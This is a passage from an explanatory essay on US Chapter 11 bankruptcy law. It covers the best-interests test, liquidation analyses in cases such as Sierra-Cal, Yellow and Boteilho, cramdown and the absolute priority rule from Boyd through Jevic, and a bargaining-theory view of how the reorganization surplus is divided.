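Each group receives money only after the one before it has received everything due to it. A supplier who files late in the example company's liquidation would therefore get nothing, because creditors who filed on time would receive only 12.5%. (Section 726 treats some late creditors as if they were on time, notably those who didn't know about the case.) If the company were solvent, the late supplier would be paid. In Chapter 11, by contrast, the court can normally disallow a late claim altogether. So it is a real question whether the best-interests test protects late creditors of a solvent company,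 and Sinanyan and Spiegel (2015) raised it in *Does the 'Best Interests' Test Protect the Tardy?*

A liquidation also takes time. If the $1m supplier's $125,000 arrived a year after the effective date, it would be worth about $113,600 on that date at a 10% discount rate. The statute requires discounting what the plan pays, but it is less clear about what the trustee would pay, because it refers to the company being liquidated "on such date". Discounting both payments seems fairer, because otherwise a slow liquidation is valued as if it were instant.

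### Small errors and large effects

Ordinary unsecured creditors are paid near the end, so they bear most of any error in estimating the sale proceeds or the claims paid before theirs. Suppose the example company's assets would fetch $62m, not $66m. The bank still receives its $50m, but the unsecured creditors' share falls from $10m to $6m, a dividend of 7.5%. If the assets would fetch $70m, the dividend is 17.5%.

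The $4m error is only about 6% of the sale estimate, but it changes the dividend by 40%. With costs and secured debt fixed, the relation is

$$\frac{\Delta d}{d} = \frac{A}{A-C-S}\times\frac{\Delta A}{A} = 6.6 \times \frac{\Delta A}{A}.$$

The multiplier grows as the unsecured creditors' share shrinks. If the bank's debt were $55m, the same assets would leave those creditors $5m, and the multiplier would be 13.2.

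For the supplier with a $1m claim, the floor could be $75,000 or $175,000, depending on which estimate the court accepts. A plan that pays fifteen cents on the dollar passes under the original estimate but fails under the higher one. Two careful appraisers could easily disagree by 6% about used machinery.

### *Sierra-Cal* with the arithmetic corrected

Because the hotel company had already sold its property, Klein had unusually reliable numbers. The company had $440,000 in cash, plus notes with a face value of $325,000, which he discounted at 12% to $275,000. He subtracted $40,000 for expenses, which left $675,000 for creditors and owners.

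A family trust had a $293,000 claim secured by the real estate. SCF, a company that the president's family also controlled, had a similar claim for $223,000 and another for $66,000, secured by furnishings and equipment. Unsecured claims came to $95,000, counting the tenant's claim at half its face value.

Nobody had recorded SCF's lien on the furnishings, so a trustee could cancel it. SCF had also received at least $10,000 during the case without the court's permission. Under section 502(d), a court must disallow every claim of a creditor who has received an avoidable transfer until that creditor gives it back. The rule therefore also suspended SCF's $223,000 real estate claim, which had no such defect. Klein held that the hypothetical liquidation must account for this rule because it would apply in a real one.

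The $675,000 is already net of the $40,000 in expenses, but his footnotes 18, 19 and 21 each mistakenly subtract the $40,000 again. The table shows the two main calculations as he printed them and with this error corrected.

| | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left for unsecured creditors if SCF's claims count | $53,000 | $93,000 |
| Dividend on $95,000 of unsecured claims | 56% | 98% |
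| Left for unsecured creditors if the court disallows SCF's claims | $342,000 | $382,000 |
| Left for owners after unsecured creditors are paid with interest | $238,000 | $278,000 |

Klein estimated that the plan would pay unsecured creditors between 90% and 100% of their claims in present value. He said the plan would have passed if SCF's claims had counted, since 90% is far more than 56%. On the corrected figures, the plan would have had to pay about 98%, so it might have failed.

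With SCF's claims disallowed, there was enough to pay unsecured creditors in full with about $9,000 of interest, and the plan didn't offer that. At the end of the hearing, the company proposed to treat SCF's $66,000 claim as unsecured. Klein calculated that this would produce a dividend of 74%. The correct figure is nearly 99%, but the mistake doesn't affect the outcome, because even 99% is less than full payment with interest.

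A better objection is that SCF would probably have acted to protect its claim in a real liquidation. By returning $10,000 and giving up a lien it was going to lose anyway, it could have been paid on its $223,000 real estate claim. On the corrected figures, unsecured creditors would then have received about 99% and the owners nothing. Klein's hypothetical gives unsecured creditors more than that only because SCF doesn't take this step. But SCF could also have taken it before the confirmation hearing, and the company's president also ran SCF, so it seems reasonable to hold insiders to the position they chose to keep.

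Valuing the tenant's claim at half its amount to reflect even odds can also overstate what the other unsecured creditors would recover. The tenant would end up with a claim for $175,000 or no claim at all, not one for $87,500. Suppose SCF's claims count, so that $93,000 is available. If the tenant wins, all unsecured creditors receive about 51%, and if the tenant loses, the others are paid in full. The others therefore recover about 75% on average, compared with 98% if the tenant's claim is counted at half its value. The shortcut did not affect the result in *Sierra-Cal*, because with SCF's claims disallowed there was enough to pay everyone even if the tenant won. It can mislead when money is short and one disputed claim makes up most of the total.

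### When the company prepares the estimate

The company usually prepares the analysis, and a lower liquidation value makes its plan easier to confirm. Hicks (2005) titled an article on the modern test *Foxes Guarding the Henhouse*. If the example company's appraiser estimated $62m instead of $66m, the plan could pay a dissenting supplier $50,000 less on a $1m claim.

Kermani and Ma considered whether companies understate liquidation values to justify reorganizing. They thought the incentive might not be very strong, because the median company in their sample was worth about twice as much in operation as in liquidation. Their argument is good when the question is whether to reorganize, but weaker when it is how to divide the value, because a plan can save a valuable business and still pay one class barely more than it would get in liquidation. A lower liquidation estimate then benefits whoever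 keeps the rest.

Their comparisons with outside evidence are more reassuring. Auctions of aerospace equipment recovered about 28% of its depreciated cost, compared with an estimate of 32% in the analyses for that industry. For construction equipment, auctions recovered about 55%, compared with roughly 60% implied by the analyses. If companies systematically understated these values, one would expect their estimates to be lower than the auction recoveries. Total values were also similar to what trustees collected in actual Chapter 7 cases in the same industries.

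But an average can be accurate even if many individual estimates are not. A gap like the one between 28% and 32% is small for a study of industries, but in the example company's sale estimate it would be $8m or $9m, nearly all of the unsecured creditors' share. The sample also includes only companies that emerged from Chapter 11, so it leaves out plans that failed because a court rejected the analysis.

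The usual reply to Hicks's concern is that opponents can challenge the estimate. The plan's proponent has the burden of proof, and objectors can cross-examine its expert and call their own. A recent example is *In re Yellow Corporation*, which Judge Goldblatt of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware issued in November 2025.

Yellow was one of the largest trucking companies in the United States until it shut down in 2023. It sold its assets for about $2 billion and repaid its secured lenders, and its plan would put the rest into a trust to settle the remaining claims and pay creditors. The investment firm MFN, Yellow's largest shareholder and also a creditor, argued that creditors would receive more in Chapter 7. As a shareholder, MFN stood to gain if a trustee fought the pension funds' large claims and pursued Yellow's lawsuit against the Teamsters union. In that lawsuit,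 Yellow was seeking $137 million in damages, plus compensation for the loss of a business it valued at about $1.5 billion.

Yellow's financial adviser, Brian Whittman, estimated that unsecured creditors would receive 18.7% under the plan and 16.4% in Chapter 7. The table shows his more pessimistic scenario and the court's revision of it, in millions of dollars.

| | Plan | Chapter 7, Whittman | Chapter 7, court |
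|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value before these deductions | 600.0 | 600.0 | 600.0 |
| Trustee's fee and professionals | 0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Further litigation | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Administrative and priority claims paid | 243.4 | 235.7 | 235.7 |
| Small claims that the plan pays in full | 45.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for general unsecured creditors | 311.1 | 328.3 | 278.3 |
| General unsecured claims | 1,664.0 | 1,996.8 | 1,747.2 |
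| Dividend | 18.7% | 16.4% | 15.9% |

In Whittman's version, Chapter 7 leaves more money for general unsecured creditors than the plan does. The Chapter 7 dividend is lower only because he assumed a new filing deadline would increase claims by 20%. On cross-examination, he didn't dispute that late claims so far came to only $8m, about half a percent of the total. Goldblatt cut the increase to 5%.

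That change alone would have raised the Chapter 7 dividend to 18.8%, just above the plan's 18.7%. But Goldblatt also thought that a trustee new to the case would prolong the litigation by 18 to 24 months, at a cost of $50m, and would probably have the same amount to distribute before deducting that cost. With the $50m included, the plan passed the test, and MFN appealed.

Goldblatt expected higher costs because Yellow's main bankruptcy lawyers had been charging about $3.5m a month, and the top estimate of distributable value had fallen from $900m to $700m in a year. He had also presided over 61 Chapter 7 business cases. He admitted that nobody could prove the prediction right or wrong on the information then available.

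With a 5% increase in claims, any further litigation cost above about $1.6m brings the group's overall Chapter 7 dividend below the plan's, so the $50m estimate didn't need to be precise for the group as a whole. But the test applies separately to each company, and Goldblatt didn't recalculate the dividend for each one. He reasoned that every company would pass if the overall Chapter 7 dividend was no higher than Whittman's 16.4%. That requires the extra litigation to cost at least $41m, so the $50m estimate could be too high by only about $9m.

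Whittman's separate figures for the companies are also open to question. In his main analysis, creditors of three subsidiaries recovered more in Chapter 7 than under the plan. In a second version, he charged the costs of Chapter 7 to those three companies alone, and their creditors recovered less than under the plan. Goldblatt accepted this because a company liquidating by itself would lose the savings from sharing costs with the group. That makes sense if only those three go into Chapter 7, but if the whole group does, they would presumably share the costs, and the plan might fail the test for their creditors.

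Yellow gives some support to both sides of the argument about who prepares the estimate. The 20% assumption favored the plan, and cross-examination showed that it had little support. But MFN had the money and the motive to challenge it. The disclosure statement contained no detailed liquidation analysis, so MFN had to obtain Whittman's through discovery, as a six-page spreadsheet in barely legible type. For a supplier with a $1m claim, even a five-percentage-point increase in the dividend is worth only $50,000, and hiring an expert to win it could easily cost more. Courts have to make the comparison even if nobody objects, but then they have only the company's evidence.

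### When nothing would be left

Sometimes the calculation produces a negative number. Boteilho Hawaii Enterprises, a dairy and cattle company, proposed a plan that paid general unsecured creditors nothing. The company estimated that a liquidation would fall between $261,000 and $414,000 short of paying the creditors ahead of them. General unsecured creditors don't have to make up such a shortfall, so they would receive nothing in a liquidation, and a plan that pays them nothing satisfies the test.

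Members of a family that had once agreed to buy the dairy objected. Their expert first estimated that a liquidation would leave as much as $1.96m for unsecured creditors, including $1m for the lease on the cattle ranch. Much of the disagreement was about what the herd and the leases were worth. The company said its dairy cows were inbred and malnourished and would fetch 25 to 30 cents a pound. The expert, who had not inspected them, assumed a dollar a pound. An appraiser had valued the dairy lease alone at $1.15m. The bankruptcy court valued the dairy lease, the dairy herd, the buildings and the equipment together at $700,000, because the family had agreed to pay that price for them in 2020.

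The bankruptcy court also assumed that a trustee couldn't sell the cattle on the mainland, reasoning that shipping them would cost $561,000 in advance and the company had only about $68,000 in cash. The U.S. Bankruptcy Appellate Panel of the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Boteilho Hawaii Enterprises, Inc* (2024) that this was a mistake, because there was no evidence about who would have to pay the freight or when. The panel still upheld the plan because, even using the objectors' method of valuing the beef cattle, it calculated a shortfall of about $1.04m before counting the ranch lease, so a lease worth $1m would still have left nothing.

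That margin is smaller than it looks. The panel's calculation includes $270,000 of tax on the sale of the cattle, which is exactly 20% of the $1.35m at which the objectors' expert first valued the whole herd. The panel valued the beef cattle at about $583,000 before freight and included the dairy herd in the $700,000, so the tax was probably lower. The objectors' expert had told the bankruptcy court that a properly handled sale would incur no capital gains tax, though he didn't explain how. On appeal, the objectors didn't challenge the figures for the debts and expenses that would be paid before their claims. A lower tax would have mattered only if a trustee could have sold the lease quickly for close to $1m. The bankruptcy court thought that unlikely, and caring for the beef cattle would have cost another $75,000 or so a month.

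Because unsecured creditors can't receive less than zero, a calculation based on the average sale price can also understate what they would receive on average. Suppose the example company's assets are equally likely to fetch $46m or $86m. The average price is still $66m, which gives a dividend of 12.5%. But unsecured creditors would receive nothing at $46m and 37.5% at $86m, for an average of 18.75%. This average is higher because the bank absorbs part of the loss at the lower price but doesn't share in the gain at the higher one.

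Estimates in real cases can be very uncertain. In an analysis that Kermani and Ma reproduce, Sorenson Communications expected to raise between $220m and $323m. Klein used probabilities for the tenant's claim, and there is no obvious reason to treat sale prices differently. If courts used probabilities for sale prices too, few floors would be exactly zero, since there is usually some chance of a surprisingly good sale. Companies could then no longer pay a class nothing just because the most likely sale leaves nothing for it. But creditors with almost no prospect of payment could hold up a plan by arguing about remote possibilities, so courts have some reason to settle for the most likely outcome when the shortfall is large.

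## Cramdown and the absolute priority rule

Suppose the example company proposes a plan that leaves the bank's $50m loan in place, gives the unsecured creditors notes worth twenty cents on the dollar, or $16m in total, and lets the owners keep shares worth the remaining $34m. A liquidation would pay the unsecured creditors only 12.5 cents on the dollar, so the plan passes the best-interests test for all of them. Whether the owners can keep $34m while these creditors lose $64m depends on how the unsecured class votes.

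If the class accepts, a supplier that voted no receives $200,000 on its $1m claim. It can't object that the owners, who rank below it, are keeping more than twice what all the unsecured creditors together receive.

If the class rejects the plan, the company needs a cramdown, and the absolute priority rule applies. The owners then can't keep anything on account of their old shares unless the unsecured class receives its full $80m. Only $50m is left after the bank's debt, so the owners get nothing. If the whole $50m goes to the unsecured creditors, they receive 62.5 cents on the dollar, and the same supplier receives $625,000.

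| | Bank | Unsecured creditors | Owners | Unsecured dividend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chapter 7 liquidation | $50m | $10m | $0 | 12.5% |
| The company's plan, if the class accepts | $50m | $16m | $34m | 20% |
| A plan that follows absolute priority | $50m | $50m | $0 | 62.5% |

According to the House report of 1977, though, a court can confirm or reject a plan but can't rewrite one. It therefore won't simply award the class $50m. Somebody has to propose a plan on the better terms, and at first only the company can. By voting no, the class can hold out for anything up to $50m, but it risks that no better plan follows and the business goes to a break-up sale.

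### One class of creditors has to accept

Under section 1129(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, a court can override a class's rejection of a plan only if the plan's proponent asks it to. Section 1129(a)(10) also requires that at least one impaired class of claims has accepted the plan, not counting insiders' votes.

This requirement could stop the example company's plan. If the plan leaves the bank's rights unchanged, the unsecured creditors are the only impaired class of claims. The owners may vote yes, but they hold interests rather than claims, so their vote doesn't satisfy the requirement. If the unsecured class votes no, the court can't cram down the plan, however fair its terms. The company would therefore want to impair the bank's claim slightly, perhaps by extending its loan, and persuade the bank to vote yes.

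The accepting class can hold a tiny share of the debt. In *Bank of America v. 203 North LaSalle Street Partnership* (1999), a real estate partnership owed the bank about $93m, secured by fifteen floors of a Chicago office building. Those floors were worth $54.5m. The bank opposed the plan, but a class of trade creditors accepted it. Their claims totaled $90,000, about a tenth of one percent of the debt. The plan paid them in full but without interest, which was enough to make them impaired.

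A vote like that is poor evidence that creditors as a group support a plan. It also gives a company a reason to impair a friendly class just to get its vote. The lender in *In re Coltex Loop Central Three Partners* (text on FindLaw), a slightly earlier case about a Houston office building, accused the owners of doing this with tax claims. The Second Circuit rejected the plan on other grounds and didn't decide the point.

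### Unfair discrimination

A cramdown plan also may not "discriminate unfairly" against a class that has rejected it. This condition concerns how the plan treats creditors of equal rank, while the absolute priority rule concerns how it treats those ranked below the rejecting class.

The House report illustrates it with three unsecured debts of $100 each, owed to suppliers, senior lenders and junior lenders. The junior lenders have agreed to give their share to the senior lenders until the senior debt is fully paid, but they have promised the suppliers nothing. If there is $45 to distribute, each debt is allotted $15, and the junior lenders' $15 goes to the senior lenders. The suppliers therefore get $15, the senior lenders $30 and the junior lenders nothing.

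Now suppose the senior lenders' share falls to $25 and the junior lenders receive $5. The suppliers can't object, because they still receive $15 however the lenders divide the other $30. The senior lenders can object because their agreement with the junior lenders entitles them to two dollars for every dollar that goes to the suppliers, and they are getting less. They can also object under the absolute priority rule, since from their point of view the junior lenders rank below them.

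Taking the $5 away from the junior lenders doesn't cure the discrimination. If the suppliers get $15 and the senior lenders get $25, the senior lenders recover more per dollar of debt than the suppliers do, but still less than twice as much.

The junior lenders have rights of their own once the senior debt is fully paid. If a plan pays the suppliers $55, the two groups of lenders should together receive $110. The senior lenders can take only $100 of that, so the junior lenders should have at least $10, and a plan that gives them $1 discriminates unfairly against them.

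The same payments can be fair to one class and unfair to another, so a court has to assess the plan separately for each class that rejected it.

### "Fair and equitable" treatment

The other condition, that the plan be "fair and equitable" to each rejecting class, works differently for secured creditors, unsecured creditors and owners.

A plan can be "fair and equitable" to secured creditors in three ways. They can keep their liens and receive cash payments over time, worth at least as much today as their interest in the collateral. The company can sell the collateral, with the lien moving to the proceeds. Or they can receive the "indubitable equivalent" of their claims. The Code's sponsors said that handing over the collateral or granting a lien on similar property would clearly qualify, but that unsecured notes or shares in the company would not. The example company could therefore make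 its bank wait ten years for its $50m, provided the company paid enough interest to compensate for the delay.

For unsecured creditors, the plan must either pay the class in full or give nothing to anyone below it on account of their junior claims or interests. Full payment is measured in present value and can be made in any kind of property, including shares. A similar rule protects owners. Holders of preferred stock with a fixed liquidation preference, for example, must receive at least that amount unless the plan gives nothing to owners ranking below them. Ordinary shareholders usually have nobody below them, so a plan can leave them with nothing if their shares are worthless.

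A class also may not receive more than it is owed. The drafters left this limit out of the final text, but the sponsors called the omission a matter of style and expected courts to enforce the limit. It mainly protects lower-ranking classes. If the example company were worth $140m and the plan gave all its shares to the unsecured creditors, they would receive $90m for debts of $80m, and the owners could object. The owners have a stake to protect only if the business is worth more than its $130m of debt.

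Unlike the best-interests test, a cramdown therefore usually requires a going-concern valuation. The House report predicted that almost every cramdown would need one. Paying the unsecured creditors in shares reduces the damage from a valuation error. If a court values the example company at $100m and it turns out to be worth $120m, creditors who own all the shares receive the additional $20m, while creditors with notes for a fixed $50m would receive none of it.

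### How the rule began

The absolute priority rule came out of nineteenth-century railroad receiverships and is older than any federal statute on corporate reorganization. Ayer (1989), in *Rethinking Absolute Priority After Ahlers*, gives a simplified example of what could go wrong in such a receivership. A railroad owes $100 to bondholders with a mortgage and $20 to unsecured suppliers, but its earnings make it worth only $80. A court-appointed receiver sells it for $30 to a new company that the old shareholders control. The $30 goes to the bondholders, the suppliers get nothing, and the shareholders end up with an $80 railroad.

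Bondholders went along with such sales partly because most of them were also buyers. Baird and Rasmussen (1999), in *Boyd's Legacy and Blackstone's Ghost*, explain that committees representing the main groups of investors negotiated a division of the new company's securities and then bought the railroad together. Hardly anyone else could afford to bid, so the price was low. The low price didn't matter to investors who had joined the committees, because they were paid in the new securities. Investors who hadn't joined received at most a share of the sale price. The shareholders had to be included because they managed the railroad, kept its books and were one of the few sources of new money.

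A creditor outside the deal challenged this arrangement in *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. Boyd*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1913. In 1886, a man named Spaulding supplied $25,000 worth of labor and materials to the Coeur D'Alene Railroad, which later became part of the Northern Pacific. He was never paid. The Northern Pacific then went through a receivership, and its shareholders became shareholders in a new company. Boyd, who had taken over Spaulding's claim, sued the new company.

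The company argued, plausibly, that Boyd would have received nothing whether or not the shareholders received anything. The lower court had found that the senior creditors were owed more than the railroad was worth, so they were entitled to all of it and could share it with the shareholders if they liked.

A divided Supreme Court ruled for Boyd, borrowing from mortgage law. In Baird and Rasmussen's illustration, a landowner owes $100 to each of two banks, both debts are secured by the same land, and the second bank ranks behind the first. The landowner defaults, buys the land for $100 at the foreclosure sale, pays the first bank, and borrows the $100 back from it on a new mortgage. The only change is that the second bank has lost its claim, and courts treated such a sale as a fraud on that bank. The Court said the Northern Pacific's investors likewise "had changed the name but not the relation."

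The Court also refused to let Boyd's rights depend on whether the railroad had been worth less than the senior debt. If there was enough value to justify giving shares to the old shareholders, creditors had a right to that value before the shareholders did. This is persuasive because the people who said the shares were worthless had worked to keep them. But a company didn't have to pay every creditor in cash. It could make a "fair offer" of income bonds or preferred stock, and a creditor who turned the offer down couldn't later attack the reorganization.

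*Boyd* did not decide whether shareholders could receive more than they paid in. For about twenty-five years, lower courts generally followed an approach developed by Robert Swaine, a Wall Street reorganization lawyer, that became known as relative priority. Creditors had to rank ahead of shareholders in the new company, but shareholders could keep a stake even if the old company was insolvent.

Baird and Rasmussen defend the logic of this approach by pointing out that shares in an insolvent company can still be valuable. Suppose the example company, now worth $100m, is equally likely to be worth $40m or $160m in a few years. At $160m it could pay its $130m of debt and leave $30m for the owners, so their shares are worth about $15m today, ignoring interest. Absolute priority sets that value at zero, because it treats all the debts as if they were due now.

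Jerome Frank thought relative priority was too vague and too easy for insiders to exploit. By the 1930s, more of the companies in trouble were industrial firms whose bonds were held by scattered members of the public, and Frank believed these investors needed the kind of protection that courts gave to "infants, idiots and drunkards." The disagreement was partly about who the creditors were. Relative priority suited sophisticated investors who had good lawyers and dealt with each other repeatedly, but it left much more room for abuse when creditors couldn't bargain for themselves.

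### *Los Angeles Lumber* and the liquidation argument

The Supreme Court adopted Frank's position in *Case v. Los Angeles Lumber Products* (1939; text on Justia). The company, whose main asset was a shipyard, was worth $830,000 and owed bondholders about $3.8m. The plan would have given old shareholders 23% of the new company without requiring them to contribute any money. The bondholders would have received stock with a face value of about 17 cents per dollar of debt, compared with about 22 cents if they had received the whole enterprise.

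Holders of nearly 93% of the bonds approved the plan, and the objectors owned $18,500 in bonds. Justice Douglas held that the vote was irrelevant to whether the plan was fair and equitable, which the law then required in addition to the necessary votes.

The trial court had given several reasons for including the shareholders: they had standing in the community, they could provide continuity of management, they were giving up an agreement that delayed foreclosure until 1944, and keeping them in would avoid litigation. Douglas rejected all of these. He thought that accepting intangibles like continuity of management would make the rule easy to evade, that the shareholders had lost the power to delay once the case was in court, and that a judge shouldn't compensate people for the nuisance they could cause.

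The trial court had also found that the bondholders would receive substantially less if they foreclosed immediately. This was in effect a best-interests argument that creditors have no reason to complain if they do better than in a liquidation. Douglas held that the finding had no bearing on whether a plan was fair and equitable. "Submission to coercion is not the application of 'fair and equitable' standards," he wrote. Reorganization law existed partly to spare creditors the losses of a forced sale, and the shareholders were using the threat of those losses to take a share.

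Douglas also thought the trial court had assumed the wrong alternative. If it rejected the plan, it could allow time for another one instead of dismissing the case or liquidating the company, and nobody had shown that a fair plan was impossible. The example company's unsecured creditors are in much the same position. Twenty cents looks generous if the alternative is 12.5 cents, but not if the alternative is another plan that keeps the business running without giving the owners $34m.

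In 1978, Congress kept the absolute priority rule but limited it to classes that vote no. A court could probably confirm the *Los Angeles Lumber* plan today, as long as the bondholders who approved it also made up more than half of those voting. The dissenters, who held $18,500 of the bonds, would have only the best-interests test to protect them, and the plan seems likely to have passed it. The change weakens protection for dissenting creditors, but it lets creditors give the owners a share when they think the owners' cooperation is worth it, without having to convince a judge.

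### Owners who put in new money

Douglas let owners of an insolvent company take part only if the business needed new money and they supplied it, in return for an interest "reasonably equivalent" to what they paid. Lawyers usually call this the new value exception, although Markell (1991), in *Owners, Auctions, and Absolute Priority in Bankruptcy Reorganizations*, argued that it isn't really an exception.

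To illustrate his point, suppose the example company's owners put in $10m, which raises its value to $110m, and receive shares worth $10m. They have paid a fair price and taken nothing from the creditors, because the bank and the unsecured creditors still have $50m each. If the owners instead underpay, receiving shares worth $25m for their $10m, only $35m is left for the unsecured creditors, who lose $15m.

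The payment also has to be real. In *Norwest Bank Worthington v. Ahlers* (1988), James and Mary Ahlers wanted to keep their 840-acre Minnesota farm without fully paying their bank. The Eighth Circuit thought their farming and management skills could count as new value, and outlined a plan that would have paid unsecured claims in installments over more than ten years. The installments carried no interest, so in present value those creditors would not have been paid in full. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a promise of future work was not enough.

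According to Ayer, the Ahlerses also argued that the bank was losing nothing, because it would receive as much as the farm would bring in a liquidation. The Court rejected this as well. Ayer thought that this part of the decision was probably more important than the Court realized, and it is hard to disagree. If the argument had succeeded, a company could have met the absolute priority rule simply by passing the best-interests test, and a class would have gained almost nothing by voting no. (Congress relaxed the absolute priority rule somewhat for individual debtors in 2005.)

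Courts developed a five-part test under which the owners' contribution had to be new, substantial, in money or money's worth, necessary to the reorganization, and reasonably equivalent to what they kept. Judges still had to decide what a fair price was, sometimes with very little evidence. In *Coltex*, the partners offered about $3.4m to fund a plan that would let them keep the Houston building. The bankruptcy court valued the building at $2.95m, but the lender's appraisals put it at $5.7m. If the lender was right, the partners were getting a very good deal. They had approached only one other source of finance in about a year, and the lender had a plan ready that would have paid outside unsecured creditors in full. The Second Circuit refused to let the partners keep the building.

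Foreclosure would have left the *LaSalle* partners with about $20m in personal taxes, an unusual reason to keep their property. Their plan offered $6.125m over five years, worth about $4.1m at the time, for complete ownership of the reorganized partnership. The plan would pay the bank's $54.5m secured claim in full, though seven to ten years late, and about 16% of the $38.5m that the building's value didn't cover. Nobody else could invest, and the bankruptcy court refused to let the bank propose a plan of its own.

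Nobody claimed that the bank would do better in a liquidation, so the plan satisfied the best-interests test. But the Supreme Court held that it violated the absolute priority rule. Justice Souter treated the exclusive right to buy the ownership as property in itself, and asked why only the old owners should have it. If they were offering the best price available, they didn't need protection from other bidders, and if they weren't, they were getting a bargain because they were the old owners. A judge's opinion that the price was fair couldn't replace some kind of market test.

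Justice Stevens objected that the statute doesn't mention auctions, that nobody had asked for one, and that the bank was no longer disputing the valuation. He also noted that the tax benefit depended on the partners keeping ownership. This is the strongest part of his dissent, since an outsider had no $20m tax bill to avoid and so no obvious reason to pay much to own a building worth far less than its mortgage.

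But the bank could have competed even if outsiders wouldn't. If it had been allowed to propose its own plan, it could have threatened to sell the building, and the partners might then have paid much more than $4.1m to avoid the tax. The exclusive right let them keep most of that saving. Souter's rule therefore makes sense even where the owners are the only natural buyers, because competition also affects how they and the creditors divide the gain from a deal.

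The Court didn't decide whether the 1978 Code allows owners to buy in at all over a class's objection. It also left open whether a market test requires competing plans or only competing bids for the same shares. Baird and Rasmussen called the underlying question the most important open one in the Bankruptcy Code. (They had been on opposite sides of the case. One wrote a brief supporting the bank, and the other worked with the partnership's lawyers.)

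Markell had already proposed competing plans, including plans in which creditors bid with the debt they were owed. He would have dropped the requirement that the owners' money be necessary, because an owner's bid gives other bidders information about a business the owner knows well. That seems right as long as others really can bid. In *Coltex*, where others couldn't bid, asking whether the partners' money was necessary at least drew attention to how little the partners had looked for money elsewhere.

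### Gifts from senior creditors

A secured lender may want to give the owners something it doesn't owe them, perhaps because it needs them to run the business. If the money would otherwise go to the lender, the creditors ranked between them seem to lose nothing. The Northern Pacific made essentially this argument in *Boyd*, and the 1978 Senate report accepted a version of it.

In the Senate's example, a company worth $1.5m owes $1.2m to senior creditors and $0.5m to junior creditors. Under strict priority, the senior creditors would get $1.2m, the junior creditors $0.3m and the shareholders nothing. The senior creditors agree to take $1.1m and let the shareholders have $0.1m. Under the Senate report's approach, a court could have confirmed this plan even if the junior creditors voted against it, because they would still get their $0.3m.

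The argument's weakness is that the valuation may be wrong. Suppose everyone receives shares in the new company in those proportions, and the company is really worth $1.7m, enough to pay all the creditors in full. The senior creditors' shares are then worth about $1.25m, which is more than they were owed, even after the gift. The shareholders have about $113,000, and the junior creditors have $340,000 of the $500,000 they were owed, so the junior creditors have paid for the gift. A senior creditor who controls the plan and wants the owners' support therefore has good reason to prefer a low valuation.

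The Code's sponsors explicitly rejected the Senate's example in their final statements. A senior class can't give value to a junior class over the objection of a class in between, unless the class in between receives the full amount of its claims. The House report acknowledged that this gives the creditors in between "a great deal of leverage". They can block a gift that costs them nothing and demand payment for allowing it. This is the same holdout problem, except that a whole class votes instead of a single creditor. The problem may still be worth accepting to avoid having to trust the senior creditors' valuation.

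Gifts that don't skip a class are easier to justify. The example company's bank could give up $5m to the unsecured creditors, and the owners couldn't object merely because the bank helped a class that ranks above them. A class can also consent to a gift that skips it.

### Payments outside a plan

The rules in section 1129(b) apply when a court confirms a plan, so a company might try to avoid them by distributing its money without one. In a structured dismissal, the court orders a final distribution as it ends the Chapter 11 case. Foley & Lardner's *Yes, Virginia, there is a Code Priority Scheme* describes how this could let a company and cooperating creditors make an "end-run" around absolute priority.

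Something like that happened in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* (2017). Former truck drivers for Jevic Transportation had won a judgment against the company for dismissing them without proper notice. About $8.3m of it counted as a priority wage claim, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* A committee of unsecured creditors had separately sued on behalf of the bankruptcy estate. The bankruptcy court approved distributing settlement money to general unsecured creditors, who ranked below the drivers, and the drivers got nothing, as Kortanek and Jackson (2017) explain in *Jevic Holding Corp*. A plan couldn't have done this without the drivers' agreement, because section 1129(a)(9) requires a plan to pay priority wage claims in full.

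The Third Circuit had allowed such dismissals in "rare" circumstances. An exception is appealing when a company has no prospect of a confirmable plan, because if a liquidation would pay the drivers nothing, skipping them makes them no worse off and lets somebody receive something. That argument failed in *Los Angeles Lumber* and *Ahlers*, and it has a further weakness here because the people negotiating the settlement have some control over whether a better alternative exists. They have less reason to look for one if they can leave the drivers out.

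The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that a final distribution on dismissal can't depart from the basic priority rules without the consent of the affected creditors, even in rare cases. SCOTUSblog's *Bankruptcy priority rules may not be evaded in Chapter 11 structured dismissals* describes the decision as part of a 150-year struggle over whether senior creditors and those in control of a bankruptcy can combine to skip the creditors in between.

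The decision doesn't forbid every payment out of order. Early in a case, courts often let a company pay wages or essential suppliers before other creditors, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Jevic, Bars Structured Dismissals that Violate Priority Rules* noted that Justice Breyer took care not to rule this out. The article considered the decision's effect on gifts debatable. There is good reason to treat early payments differently, because they can leave even the creditors they skip better off, which is much harder to say of a final distribution. If the example company stops paying the only supplier of a vital part, its factory may close, and the other creditors may end up with 12.5 cents instead of 20 or more.

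## The floor as a constraint on bargaining, and who gets the surplus

The example company is worth $100m if it keeps operating, but liquidating it would leave $60m for its creditors. The $40m difference is the surplus from making a deal. A plan can satisfy the best-interests test and still give the owners nearly all of that surplus, or none of it. We can use game theory to say fairly exactly how much of the division the test settles.

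### What the test rules out

Economists describe a bargaining problem by its feasible outcomes and its disagreement point. The feasible outcomes are all the combinations of payoffs that the parties could reach together, and the disagreement point is what each of them receives if they make no deal. An outcome is individually rational if it leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point. If party $i$ receives $x_i$ under the deal and would receive $d_i$ without one, the condition is

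$$x_i \ge d_i \quad \text{for every party } i.$$

In the example company, take the Chapter 7 payments as the disagreement point. The bank would get $50m, the unsecured creditors $10m and the owners nothing. The company owes the bank only $50m, so the bank gets the same amount in any deal. The other two groups share what remains of the $100m. In millions of dollars,

$$x_U + x_O = 50, \qquad x_U \ge 10, \qquad x_O \ge 0,$$

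where $x_U$ goes to the unsecured creditors and $x_O$ to the owners.

The unsecured creditors can therefore receive anything from $10m to $50m. The company's earlier proposal, which paid them $16m and left the owners with $34m, is within this range. So is a plan that follows absolute priority and gives them the whole $50m. The best-interests test excludes only payments below $10m, so the amount within the range depends on votes, cramdown and bargaining.

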